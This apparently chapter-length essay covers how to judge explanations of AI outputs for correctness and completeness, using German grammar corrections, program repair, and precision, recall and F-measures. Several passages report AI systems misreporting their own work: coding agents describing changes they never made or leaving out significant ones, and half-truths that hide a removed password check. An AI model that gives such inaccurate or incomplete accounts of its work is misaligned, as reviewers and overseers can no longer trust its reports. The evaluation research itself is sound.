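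The labels are also more lenient than a claim-by-claim count. A reason could count as grounded even if it identified the defect only partially, and it counted as spurious only if it missed the real defect. A reason that named the defect and added a false claim could therefore pass, much as the German explanation would despite *möchte*. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that look for security vulnerabilities in software, reports a far worse result. In a manual audit, about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, and flawed reasoning was as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. The task was different, but the standard was also stricter, because the audit looked for flaws anywhere in the reasoning and counted claims that nobody could verify.

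### False explanations in program repair

A false explanation can do more harm when the correction depends on it, as when a model uses its own feedback to rewrite a program that failed a test. Olausson, Inala and colleagues collected explanations of why 40 programs written by GPT-4 had failed, two per program from GPT-4 and two from human programmers (*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, 2023). Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80.

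GPT-4 then generated 25 repairs from each explanation. 33.3% of the repairs passed all the tests when it used its own explanations, and 52.6% passed when it used the human ones. On the hardest problems, which came from programming competitions, the human explanations raised the rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

Better accuracy probably explains part of this improvement, but the human explanations also differed from GPT-4's in other ways. People suggested large changes somewhat more often and expressed uncertainty in 7 of their explanations, while GPT-4 never expressed any. Olausson and colleagues also judged accuracy "at a cursory glance", so they may have missed subtler errors in either group. The GPT-4 they tested dates from March 2023, several model generations ago.

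Newer models still misdiagnose bugs. Cai and colleagues inspected 812 attempts by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to repair real Java bugs, and found what they call repair hallucinations in 72.7% of the attempts. In 45.9% of these faulty repairs, the model had changed code that wasn't causing the bug. About 16% of the faulty repairs passed every available test.

The difference between the 72.7% and the 32 in 80 from 2023 is not evidence that explanations have got worse. Cai and colleagues examined patches and other products of the repair process, not prose explanations, and they count any patch that fails to compile or fails a test as a hallucination.

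One of those products, the new tests, does resemble an explanation, because each test amounts to a claim about what the program should do and where it goes wrong. The models had to write tests that the buggy program would fail and a properly repaired one would pass. Even when a model's patch passed the developers' tests, 46% to 68% of the tests it wrote were invalid, depending on the model.

Of the 185 faulty tests that the researchers classified by hand, 64 didn't compile, which reveals little about whether the model understood the bug. But 46 left out a condition needed to trigger the bug, and 34 expected the wrong output or the wrong error, which is about as close as a test can come to a false statement. Another nine matched the model's own patch but contradicted the developers' fix. An explanation can likewise fit its correction perfectly because both rest on the same misunderstanding.

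### An explanation that says almost nothing

Suppose the model had explained the German correction with "I made some changes to your sentence." This single true statement would score 100%, while the longer explanation, which taught the learner two useful rules but made one mistake, scores 75%. Wanner and colleagues point out that measures of this kind can evaluate only what a text claims, not the relevant information it leaves out. A model could therefore learn to raise its score by making fewer and safer statements.

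In the hardware audit, all 23 vague reasons came from Llama 3.3 70B, so its pass rate depends on how vague reasons are counted. If only spurious or disputed reasons fail, 70 of its 84 reasons pass (83%). If a reason must identify the real defect to pass, 47 pass (56%).

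## Completeness: what must not be left out

The explanation "I made some changes to your sentence" can be true but incomplete. To score completeness, an evaluator needs a list of everything the explanation should mention. The score is the share of that list the explanation does mention, which researchers call recall. Completeness is harder to set up than correctness because this list has to come from outside the explanation, whereas the explanation itself supplies the statements to check for correctness.

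### Four possible lists

A complete explanation of the correction of *Ich möchte machen ein termin* could be one that includes every edit, every reason for each edit, every cause inside the model, or everything a particular reader needs.

The correction makes three edits. The invented explanation with the false claim about *möchte* mentions two of them, so its recall is 67%. The edits have four reasons, because *einen* depends on both gender and case. The explanation gives three of the four, or 75%.

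Nobody can calculate recall here, because that requires a list of the causes and nothing in the two sentences shows what led the model to produce *einen*. Even a chain of thought may leave such causes out.

Different readers need different things from an explanation. A beginner needs the rule about *machen* most of all, and may also need to know what "accusative" means, which isn't on any of the other lists. An advanced learner who forgot the capital letter needs almost no explanation.

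Comparing the original sentence with the corrected one reveals only the edits. It shows that *ein* became *einen*, but the gender of *Termin* has to come from a dictionary.

The same holds for software, where programmers attach a short note, called a commit message, to each change. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to introduce seven kinds of mismatch into accurate commit messages, such as a wrong file name, a wrong purpose or a missing change. Six other models then tried to spot the altered messages. They caught wrong file paths, components and operations more often than wrong purposes. A reader can check a file name against the change itself, but has to understand the surrounding program to work out the change's purpose.

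It is also hard to know where a list of reasons should end. *ArabiGEE* gives the example of a learner who writes "their friends came" in Arabic and puts a glottal stop on the wrong letter. The right letter depends on the vowel, which is *u* because the word is in the nominative, and the word is in the nominative because it is the subject of the verb. Each reason prompts another "why?". *ArabiGEE* stops at the syntax and has a fixed set of 374 possible reasons.

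### Other meanings of the word

Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models have used "completeness" in several other ways. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* distinguishes reasoning-completeness, which concerns the model's internal working, from output-completeness, which concerns what the model produced. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, consider an explanation complete to the extent that it also holds for similar cases. Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, apply the word to the whole activity of explaining, which is complete if explanations are available for the model's outputs on any input.

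| Meaning of "complete" | What it would require for the German correction |
|---|---|
| Describes the model's workings | An account of every step by which the model arrived at the new sentence |
| Accounts for the model's output | An account of the whole corrected sentence, including all three edits |
| Holds for similar cases | Rules that also work for other nouns and other modal verbs |
| Available for every input | An explanation for any sentence the model might correct |

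An explanation can be complete in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the model explains *einen* by saying that *einen Termin* is the usual wording. That covers the edit but doesn't help with any other noun, so it would score poorly on Sokol and Flach's measure. The rule about masculine nouns in the accusative covers the same edit and thousands of other nouns.

Singh and colleagues wrote their definition for more formal explanations, such as rules and feature-importance scores. It is too weak for free text, because a language model can nearly always produce some explanation. A model that answered "I fixed the grammar" every time would satisfy the definition.

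### What GPT-4 left out

Song and colleagues showed in 2023 that having a list of edits makes a big difference. Their figures are out of date because they used an early version of GPT-4, but later studies have kept the basic design.

They first asked GPT-4 to do everything in one step, including finding the edits. They gave it 30 pairs of German sentences, five from each of six proficiency levels, along with one worked example and a template to follow. It missed about two in five edits (recall 0.602), and about a third of those it mentioned were wrong (precision 0.675).

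Precision in this test measures whether GPT-4 mentions the right edits, so an explanation could count as correct even if its reason is false. The paper's introduction describes precision as the share of detected errors that GPT-4 explained correctly, but a footnote defines a correct mention as one that helps turn the learner's sentence into the corrected one.

The paper also reports that GPT-4 mentioned 120 edits, compared with 90 that the researchers had annotated. These counts don't fit the rates. A recall of 0.602 on 90 edits means about 54 correct mentions, while a precision of 0.675 on 120 means 81, and these should be equal. The paper relies on the rates, but they are best read as approximate.

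One of the failures involved a very short sentence. A learner wrote *Bitte antworten sreiben Sie?*, which the correction changed to *Bitte antworten und schreiben Sie.* ("Please answer and write."). GPT-4 explained the spelling of *schreiben*, but it combined the insertion of *und* with a false claim that *Sie* had moved. It didn't mention that the question mark had become a full stop.

Song and colleagues then repeated the test with a list of edits, compiled by hand, in the prompt. Precision rose to 0.862 and recall to 0.824, which cut the share of missed edits from 40% to 18%. Most of GPT-4's original omissions therefore came from failing to find an edit. The remaining omissions are harder to excuse because the prompt listed those edits.

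### A program that makes the list

Making such lists by hand for every sentence would defeat the purpose, so Song and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to make them. They trained it further on 1,598 edits that they had marked in 500 pairs of sentences. Each entry gives an operation (insert, delete, replace or relocate) and the words before and after. For the article in the German example, the entry would be "replace, *ein*, *einen*".

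Models tended to record a relocated word as a deletion and an insertion, and people also found some of these cases hard to decide. The models missed many edits when they were given only the two sentences, so the researchers added the rough differences found by an ordinary string comparison. On 50 new pairs, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached a recall of 0.923 and a precision of 0.939.

In the second step, GPT-4 received the two sentences and the list and wrote an explanation for each edit. For Chinese, GPT-4 also made the list.

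Two German teachers judged 1,986 of the resulting explanations and found 1,865, or 93.9%, fully correct. Another 29 gave a wrong reason, and 65 described the edit wrongly. In 31 of those 65, GPT-4 did not name the word it said was inserted or deleted. A Chinese teacher accepted 296 of 302 explanations, or 98.0%. The Chinese task was easier because its sentences contained about half as many edits on average.

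The 60% and 94% figures measure different things, so the second is not an improvement on the first. The 60% is the share of edits that GPT-4 mentioned, whereas the 94% is the share of its explanations that were correct, which leaves out any edit it didn't explain. The extraction program found 2,082 edits in the German sentences, 96 more than GPT-4 explained. Correct explanations therefore cover just under 90% of the extracted edits. Some of the 96 may not have been real edits, but the program will also have missed some real ones.

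The teachers counted 67 missing errors in German, which Song and colleagues treat as a minimum. In Chinese, 8 of the 310 extracted edits received no explanation, yet the teacher reported nothing missing. Either each of the eight edits was spurious or too minor to need explaining, or the teacher overlooked some gaps.

Mistakes in the list of edits also produce false explanations. In German, 12 of the 15 hallucinated errors came from such mistakes.

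An explanation can cover every edit without giving a sufficient reason, as two of GPT-4's explanations did. When a learner wrote *mit 2 Zimmer* instead of *mit 2 Zimmern* ("with 2 rooms"), GPT-4 explained that the noun had to be in the dative but didn't add that *mit* always requires the dative, a rule the learner could use again. In a Chinese example, it explained that a certain word means "serious" but not why the learner's word, "seriousness", was wrong in that position.

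### Later work on explained corrections

*EXCGEC* found an even larger effect with a much smaller model, Qwen1.5-7B-chat, which had been trained to correct Chinese sentences and then explain its edits. In one test, the model received the right correction in advance and only had to explain it. It missed 0.43% of the edits when a separate program listed them first, and 54.01% without the list. *EXCGEC* attributes the improvement to the model no longer having to align the original and corrected sentences itself.

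An edit counts as missed only if no edit the model explains overlaps with it, so the 0.43% figure doesn't mean that the explanations were thorough. *EXCGEC* requires each explanation to include an error type, a severity rating from 1 to 5 and a description. The description should contain the relevant rule, the error in this particular text and how to fix it. Because these parts are fixed, an evaluator can immediately see if one is missing.

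Other benchmarks now routinely supply the edits. In *FEANEL*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 8,700 edits from English essays by schoolchildren and asked models for an "accurate, relevant, and sufficient" explanation of each. When an edit contains several errors, the model labels it with the most important one but has to explain them all, so even a perfect list of edits can have fewer entries than there are errors to explain.

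A single mistake can also produce several edits. If a learner writes "The book wrote by her" and the correction is "The book was written by her", a string comparison finds an inserted word and a replaced one, but both belong to one mistake about the passive. *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives such cases as a reason for not listing edits first. It compared explanations written with and without such a list, found strengths and weaknesses in both, and chose not to require the list. Song and colleagues' definition avoids the problem in principle, since a teacher would explain both changes together and they would count as one edit, but a program that lists the edits may still separate them.

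*ArabiGEE* goes further than the others because it also fixes the list of reasons. Its two designers independently labelled 1,000 pairs of wrong and corrected words, and they agreed completely on 78.7% of them. In nearly a quarter of the pairs on which they disagreed, they hadn't even found the same number of errors. They then settled their differences and tested seven models against the final version. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose exactly the right set of reasons for 83.4% of the pairs and GPT-5.5 for 82.3%. (This doesn't make the models better than the designers, whose 78.7% is agreement with each other before any discussion.)

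GPT-5.5 gave completely correct explanations for 92% of the errors that needed two kinds of reason and 86% of those that needed only one, so having to give two linked reasons wasn't what made the task difficult. Both leading models did worst on errors with a purely syntactic reason, explaining only about half of them correctly, though there were only 35 such errors.

### When nobody supplies the list

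Outside such benchmarks, a model usually has to decide for itself what to mention. Coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software with little supervision, submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes with a description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests from five agents. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly mismatched with the code. This figure is rough because the score caught only 55% of the mismatches in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand.

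They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4% of these, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Another 18.8% contained little more than placeholder text. Omission was the most common fault in refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, and accounted for 40.5% of the mismatches there.

A reviewer wouldn't want every altered line described, so somebody has to judge which omissions matter. Even one can hide a serious problem. Zhang and colleagues recount how someone modified event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, in 2018 by adding a component with a hidden backdoor for stealing Bitcoin keys. They report that the commit message described a routine update and that the backdoor went unnoticed for months.

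Feedback on students' programs raises a similar problem, although the student makes the correction. In *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback*, Jacobs and Jaschke (2024) built a practice website on which GPT-4 commented on programming exercises. They checked 137 of its comments on three beginner tasks and report that 87% named at least one real issue and 62% named all the real issues. The 62% matches their count of 85 comments, but they give a count of 113 for the 87%, and 113 is 82% of 137.

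Either way, GPT-4 named at least one issue more often than it named all of them, by at least 20 percentage points. A student who fixes the only issue that GPT-4 mentioned may find that the program still fails. Some of the students' programs were already correct, which probably lowers both figures, since there was no issue to name. Results also varied by task. GPT-4 named every issue in 92% of its comments on a function that returns the larger of two numbers, but in only 51% of those on a function for compound interest.

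GPT-4's instructions in this study were to tell students just enough to work out the problem themselves and never to write code for them. A good comment therefore had to leave out the corrected line, which a professional programmer would want first.

### Should an explanation be complete at all?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. One of its main findings is that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a great many.

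Miller's example is a story from a psychological experiment, in which a man named Jones drives through a yellow light and is killed when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. The story is a few paragraphs long but contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. When participants imagined themselves as Jones's relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to change whatever was unusual about his day, such as the route if it was unfamiliar or the time if he had left work early. Participants who imagined themselves as the teenager's relatives more often changed what the teenager did.

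The philosopher Peter Railton used the term "ideal explanatory text" for an account that includes everything relevant to why an event happened. Such a text would be too long to write or read, even for a car accident. A complete causal account of a correction by a large language model would be no more usable. If good explanations are selective, it seems wrong to mark a model down for leaving causes out.

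But people select causes for a reason. Miller argues that they ask why one thing happened rather than another, and choose the causes that make the difference. If someone asks why a German sentence has *einen* rather than *einem*, the explanation needs to mention only case, because both forms are masculine. Gender is enough to explain why it isn't *eine*, because both forms are accusative. For a correction, the comparison is with the learner's original sentence. Here the learner wrote *ein*, which could result from either mistake, so the explanation has to mention both case and gender.

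So completeness can mean including everything important rather than every cause. The evaluator can then decide what the explanation is for and make a short list of what it must include. A learner who wants to avoid repeating these mistakes needs the four reasons, while a reviewer deciding whether to accept a pull request might need every change that affects how the program behaves.

The evaluator should list what an explanation must include before reading it. Otherwise it is easy to dismiss whatever a persuasive one leaves out as unimportant, or to keep adding items until a disappointing explanation fails. I don't expect a list fixed in advance to end all disagreement, since *ArabiGEE*'s designers disagreed on a fifth of the word pairs while using their own taxonomy.

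Sokol and Flach recommend adjusting an explanation to what its reader already knows. A list that suits one beginner may be too long for another.

Two examples show what the learner's list adds to Miller's argument. The sentence "*Einen* is correct" is true, but someone who thinks explanations should be selective can object that it gives no cause. "*Einen* is correct because *Termin* is masculine" answers that objection by giving one true cause, as people usually do. It still omits the accusative, which is on the learner's list. This omission matters because a learner who believes that masculine nouns always take *einen* may go on to write *Einen Termin ist wichtig* ("An appointment is important"), where the noun is the subject and the article should be *ein*.

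The second is a full log of the computation that produced the corrected sentence. For a model with seven billion parameters, it would run to billions of multiplications for every word. It is close to what *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes as the extreme of reasoning-completeness. Nobody could read it all, and even a learner with unlimited patience would be no better off, because the log would contain none of the four reasons on the learner's list, such as that *Termin* is masculine or that the infinitive goes at the end. The log of Swartout's digitalis program had the same fault on a small scale. A researcher studying the model could make more use of the log, but even as a list of causes it would be incomplete, since it wouldn't show how training had produced the parameters.

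## Whether the criteria can be separated, and how to combine them

Some researchers have merged correctness and completeness into one criterion, which takes less work to apply than two. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduced ways to measure the quality of explanations of machine-learning models. It grouped the measures into 41 types and sorted these by seven qualities that an explanation should have. One of these qualities, fidelity, covers both correctness and completeness, and means that the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.

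### The case for a single criterion

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that correctness and completeness are different ideas. Their examples are heatmaps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that a model relied on. A heatmap is correct but incomplete if it marks only one of several features that mattered, and complete but partly incorrect if it marks all of them along with some irrelevant ones. They give three reasons for merging the criteria anyway.

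A heatmap that leaves out a key feature and one that adds an irrelevant feature both misrepresent the model. Neither fault is acceptable, but that doesn't make them the same fault. Dembinsky and colleagues also object to explanations that change when someone runs the same method twice on the same input, and they give that fault its own criterion.

They also argue that the two are hard to assess separately. To find out whether a heatmap marks anything irrelevant, an evaluator has to know what the model relied on, and that information also shows whether anything is missing. But the same evidence can support two scores. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) tests heatmaps by giving the model only the marked pixels. A heatmap is complete if a label that had a high probability for the whole image still has a high probability for those pixels. It is sound if a label that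 had a low probability for the whole image still has a low one.

Dembinsky and colleagues want their criteria to be independent, and they conclude that two criteria that nobody can separate should count as one. Their own heatmaps suggest that correctness and completeness can be separated, since each heatmap has one fault without the other. Their framework also allows a measure to fit more than one criterion, and nine of the 41 types of measure already count, at least partly, towards two.

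The music recommender study provides a different kind of support for merging the two criteria. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants to rate how accurate the explanations they received were and, separately, whether they included everything important. On average, the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The researchers expected people who received sound but incomplete explanations to rate them as more sound than complete, and people who received complete but unsound ones to do the reverse. But both groups rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete.

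This finding is about what readers notice. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't look inside the recommender. The low-soundness group rightly rated its explanations low on accuracy, but also rated them low on completeness, although they were among the most complete in the study. If readers can't tell which fault an explanation has, evaluators have a reason to check for each one.

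### What a merged score hides

A single low score doesn't show whether the writer should remove a false statement or add something missing.

The two faults also occur separately in text. Suppose a patch adds a null check and renames a variable. "I added a null check" is true but leaves out the renaming. "I added a null check, renamed the variable and made the function faster" covers both changes, but the claim about speed is false.

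Finding omissions also differs from finding errors because it requires a list of what the explanation should include. Sometimes only one of the two criteria needs testing. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) considers explanations that consist of a simpler model imitating a complicated one. These are always complete, in the sense that they contain enough information to compute an output for any input. Their soundness varies, and an evaluator can measure it by how often the two models' predictions agree.

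False claims and omissions may also harm different people. The false claim about *möchte* could mislead a learner who is unsure of verb endings, but one who knows them will ignore it. The missing rule about *machen* harms only a learner who doesn't already know where the infinitive goes. In software, people harmed by an omission may never see the explanation. Most people at risk from the backdoor in event-stream would have had no reason to read its commit messages.

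"Fidelity" can still be a useful heading. Sokol and Flach use it that way, with soundness and completeness as two separate measures underneath.

### Half-truths

In a half-truth, every statement is true but an omission leads the reader to a false belief. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls this "paltering" when the omission is intentional, and lists it among the faults an LLM judge should look for.

Suppose a patch rewords an error message and also removes a password check. The model explains, "I made the error message clearer." This is true, but a reviewer will probably take it to mean that nothing else important changed.

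In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady list truthfulness and completeness as separate conditions for explanations, although their argument for completeness seems to make every omission a kind of falsehood. They argue that explanations must be complete because "missing information distorts the truth". Readers fill the gaps from their own understanding of the world and may reach false conclusions about how a model behaves.

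It is right to separate correctness from completeness, because some omissions don't mislead the reader. "I made several changes, including a clearer error message" also leaves out the password check, but the reviewer can tell from it that there were other changes, so it is less misleading than the original explanation, though just as incomplete. "I only made the error message clearer" is false. All three versions are incomplete, but whether each is also incorrect depends on what it states or leads a reader to believe.

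Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, propose a way to check those beliefs too. In their example, the known fact is that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up by 10%. But anyone who hears this will think that tariffs might go up for the other countries, which the original fact doesn't support.

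Chan and colleagues suggest asking a language model to list the inferences readers are likely to draw from a statement, then checking each inference against the evidence. The statement's score is the share of inferences that pass. They call this "claim expansion". They haven't tested it, and they warn that the model may produce irrelevant inferences.

For the patch, the evaluator would add "nothing else important changed" to the list of claims and mark it false, and would also record the password check as missing. The half-truth therefore fails on both criteria. That is reasonable if the two scores stay separate, but a combined score would penalize one omission twice. If the scores were combined, I would count the omission only under completeness, because the list of required items is fixed in advance, while readers may differ on what the explanation implies.

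Claim expansion also works only if the evaluator can find what the explanation left out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which studied misleading previews of news stories, found that open-source models often missed omissions because they failed to compare the preview with its full context. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to contrast the two matched or beat one with 235 billion parameters. *RCMN* (2026) gave models a message and some context but not the fuller evidence behind it. The models could often predict how readers would interpret the message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when something was missing. A code reviewer has an advantage because the full patch is available for comparison.

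### Precision, recall and F1

An evaluator who needs one number can calculate correctness as precision and completeness as recall, then take their harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. The explanation "I made some changes to your sentence" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0, so its F1 is 0, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

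For the German explanation, with three of its four claims true (0.75) and two of the three edits covered (0.67), F1 is 0.71.

However, these two ratios count different things, since one numerator is three claims and the other is two edits. Precision and recall normally share a numerator, the number of items that are both mentioned and on the list. An evaluator could instead count edits for both ratios. The explanation mentions three edits, two of which are real, and the correction contains three. Or the evaluator could count reasons for both. The explanation gives four reasons, and three of them are among the four it should give.

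| What the evaluator counts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for precision, edits for recall | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
| Edits for both | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Reasons for both | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

Mixing the units also rewards padding. If the explanation added that German has three genders and that *machen* is a verb, five of its six claims would be true. Its F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.74, although the learner would learn nothing more about the correction. Neither addition would change the score if the evaluator counted edits or reasons throughout.

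The earlier paper *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) used similar scores, but combined completeness with relevance instead of truth. Relevance was the share of facts in an explanation that experts didn't consider irrelevant to the question. The paper also had an all-or-nothing measure of completeness, which equaled 1 only if the explanation included every fact that experts had rated important.

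### Expert grades in SFBench

Evaluators can also grade each explanation as a whole, which avoids counting claims. Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) collected 197 expert-written claims in materials science for *SFBench* and asked models to judge whether each was feasible and explain why. The prompt included worked examples, such as the claim that adding gallium makes an iron alloy harder to fracture. That claim is infeasible because gallium melts at about 30°C and seeps between the grains of the metal, which makes the alloy brittle.

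Experts grade each explanation for correctness on a five-level scale from "unsound" to "sound", and for completeness on another from "incomplete" to "complete". The levels on each scale are normalized to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Costello and colleagues average each set of grades over all the claims, then calculate F1 from the two averages. A system whose explanations were all "mostly sound" (0.75) and "adequate" (0.5) would get 0.6.

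What counts as complete depends on the verdict. One good reason is enough to show that a claim is infeasible, but an explanation of why a claim is feasible has to cover every crucial aspect. Similarly, a single bug is enough to show that a program is faulty, but an explanation of a correction has to cover all the bugs it fixed.

The grading has two weaknesses. Citations count towards both scores, so one missing citation can lower both. F1 is also calculated from the average scores, so it can hide how bad the individual explanations are. If half of a system's explanations were sound but incomplete and the other half complete but unsound, both averages and F1 would be 0.5, even though each explanation would have an F1 of 0 by itself.

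The published *SFBench* results cover only the feasibility verdicts. Of OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, each newer model agreed more closely with the experts, but none agreed with them as closely as the experts agreed with one another. The results include no correctness or completeness scores for the models' explanations, so *SFBench* offers a way to combine the criteria but no evidence yet of how well models meet them.

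### Longer explanations

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel and colleagues measured how many of the factors behind a model's answers appear in its longer explanations, and how many irrelevant factors those explanations add. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the word had influenced the answer, so the explanation should mention it.

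In one example, the model had to decide whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. It was 99.8% confident that the text left this open. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe a building in the text, the model became 93.8% confident that the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned that he was sweeping the ground but didn't mention "greyish".

Siegel and colleagues calculated what share of the words that mattered appeared in the explanations (the true positive rate, or recall) and what share of the words that didn't matter appeared in them (the false positive rate). An older test used only the true positive rate, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation.

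Neither rate depends on what share of the inserted words matters. Precision does, and the researchers found that scores based on correlation do too. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. Suppose a model mentioned 60% of the words that mattered and 20% of those that didn't. Out of 1,000 inserted words, it would mention about 8 that mattered and 197 that didn't, for a precision of 4%. If half the words had mattered, the same two rates would give a precision of 75%.

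Their measure, F-AUROC, compares a model's explanations at several lengths. The researchers ask for explanations that are very concise, concise, comprehensive or very comprehensive, and add a fifth setting with no instruction about length. They plot each setting's true positive rate against its false positive rate, add the points (0, 0), for mentioning nothing, and (1, 1), for mentioning everything, and join the outermost points with straight lines. F-AUROC is the area under those lines. It is 1 for a model that mentions exactly the words that mattered, and 0.5 if its mentions carry no information about which words those were.

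The invented model above has a point at (0.2, 0.6), which gives it an F-AUROC of 0.70. Suppose its longer explanations mention 75% of the words that mattered and 50% of those that didn't. They are more complete, but the new point, (0.5, 0.75), lies on the line from (0.2, 0.6) to (1, 1), so the score stays at 0.70. The model could have achieved the same rates by giving its short explanation five times out of eight and repeating the whole question the other three times.

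Within each family of models, the larger ones had a higher F-AUROC, and the score also rose with accuracy on the original questions. The largest models could therefore mention more of what mattered without a matching increase in irrelevant mentions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, gave control over length but did not clearly improve F-AUROC.

The study covered 75 models, all now well behind the best available. Its test was crude, because a word counted as mentioned even if it was described as irrelevant. The questions also tested everyday common sense, where the reason that sounds right to a person often leads to the right answer. A model could therefore score well by giving plausible reasons, even if they weren't the reasons behind its answers.

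### Weights for different readers

F1 treats the two criteria as equally important. A weighted version, Fβ, doesn't:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β below 1 give more weight to correctness, and values above 1 give more weight to completeness. The table applies the measure to two partial repairs of the German explanation, with precision calculated over claims and recall over edits.

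| Version | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| *Möchte* claim deleted | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| *Machen* rule added, *möchte* claim kept | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

F0.5 is probably the best measure for learners, because it gives a higher score to the version without the false claim. Learners often can't tell that a rule is false, and they may apply it to sentences they would otherwise have got right. An omission leaves them no worse off, and they can still see the corrected sentence. But an explanation that leaves out the rule about *machen* isn't good enough for a beginner, whatever its score.

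F2 suits a code reviewer better, provided the list contains the changes that affect how the program behaves. The reviewer can catch many false descriptions by comparing the explanation with the patch, but may not look closely at a change that the explanation doesn't mention. False claims about a change's purpose are harder to catch, so correctness still needs some weight.

An auditor deciding whether a model or its code is safe to use shouldn't rely on a weighted average. An explanation that covers 19 of 20 required items has a recall of 0.95, even if the missing item is the removal of a password check. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't distinguish dangerous omissions from harmless ones. The auditor should list the items that an explanation must mention and fail it if any are missing, as in the all-or-nothing measure from 2021. The auditor also needs a separate limit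 on false and irrelevant statements, because otherwise a model could pass by mentioning everything.

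## Whether the stated reason is what changed the model's answer

In the strictest sense, the explanation "I wrote *einen* because *Termin* is masculine" is correct only if the noun's gender led the model to write *einen*.

### Explanations requested afterwards

Suppose a user receives the corrected German sentence and asks, "Why did you change *ein*?" The model runs again on a text that now includes the correction and the question, and generates a likely continuation. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that this is all that happens. Nothing in the procedure requires the explanation to report how the model produced the correction. Such a report would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from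 outside the process they appear to describe. Requesting the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still doesn't report how the model produced it.

Sarkar illustrates the harm with New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases contained it.

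However, Sarkar's argument that an explanation cannot reflect the process depends on the model having no access to information about that process while writing. It may have some, because the same parameters produce both texts, and a model explaining itself within the same conversation can draw on the activations for the earlier words, though it may not do so. The argument establishes that a requested explanation need not describe the process, but experiments would have to determine whether it ever does.

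Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model mostly needs to know what the formula does. A learner can likewise use the rule about masculine nouns whether or not the model used it.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

If an explanation reveals what a model's answer depended on, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

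For example, the model under test reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. The researchers then choose a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age. Another model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will decide about the second patient, once from the original question and answer alone and once with the explanation as well.

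The researchers report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, with five predictors. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

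Any sensible explanation might help, though, even one written without knowledge of the model. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. So explanations from other families supplied about nine tenths of the benefit, and only the remaining tenth is evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. That tenth appeared in all five families. It can't come entirely from hidden reasoning text, because the Gemma 3 models don't write any.

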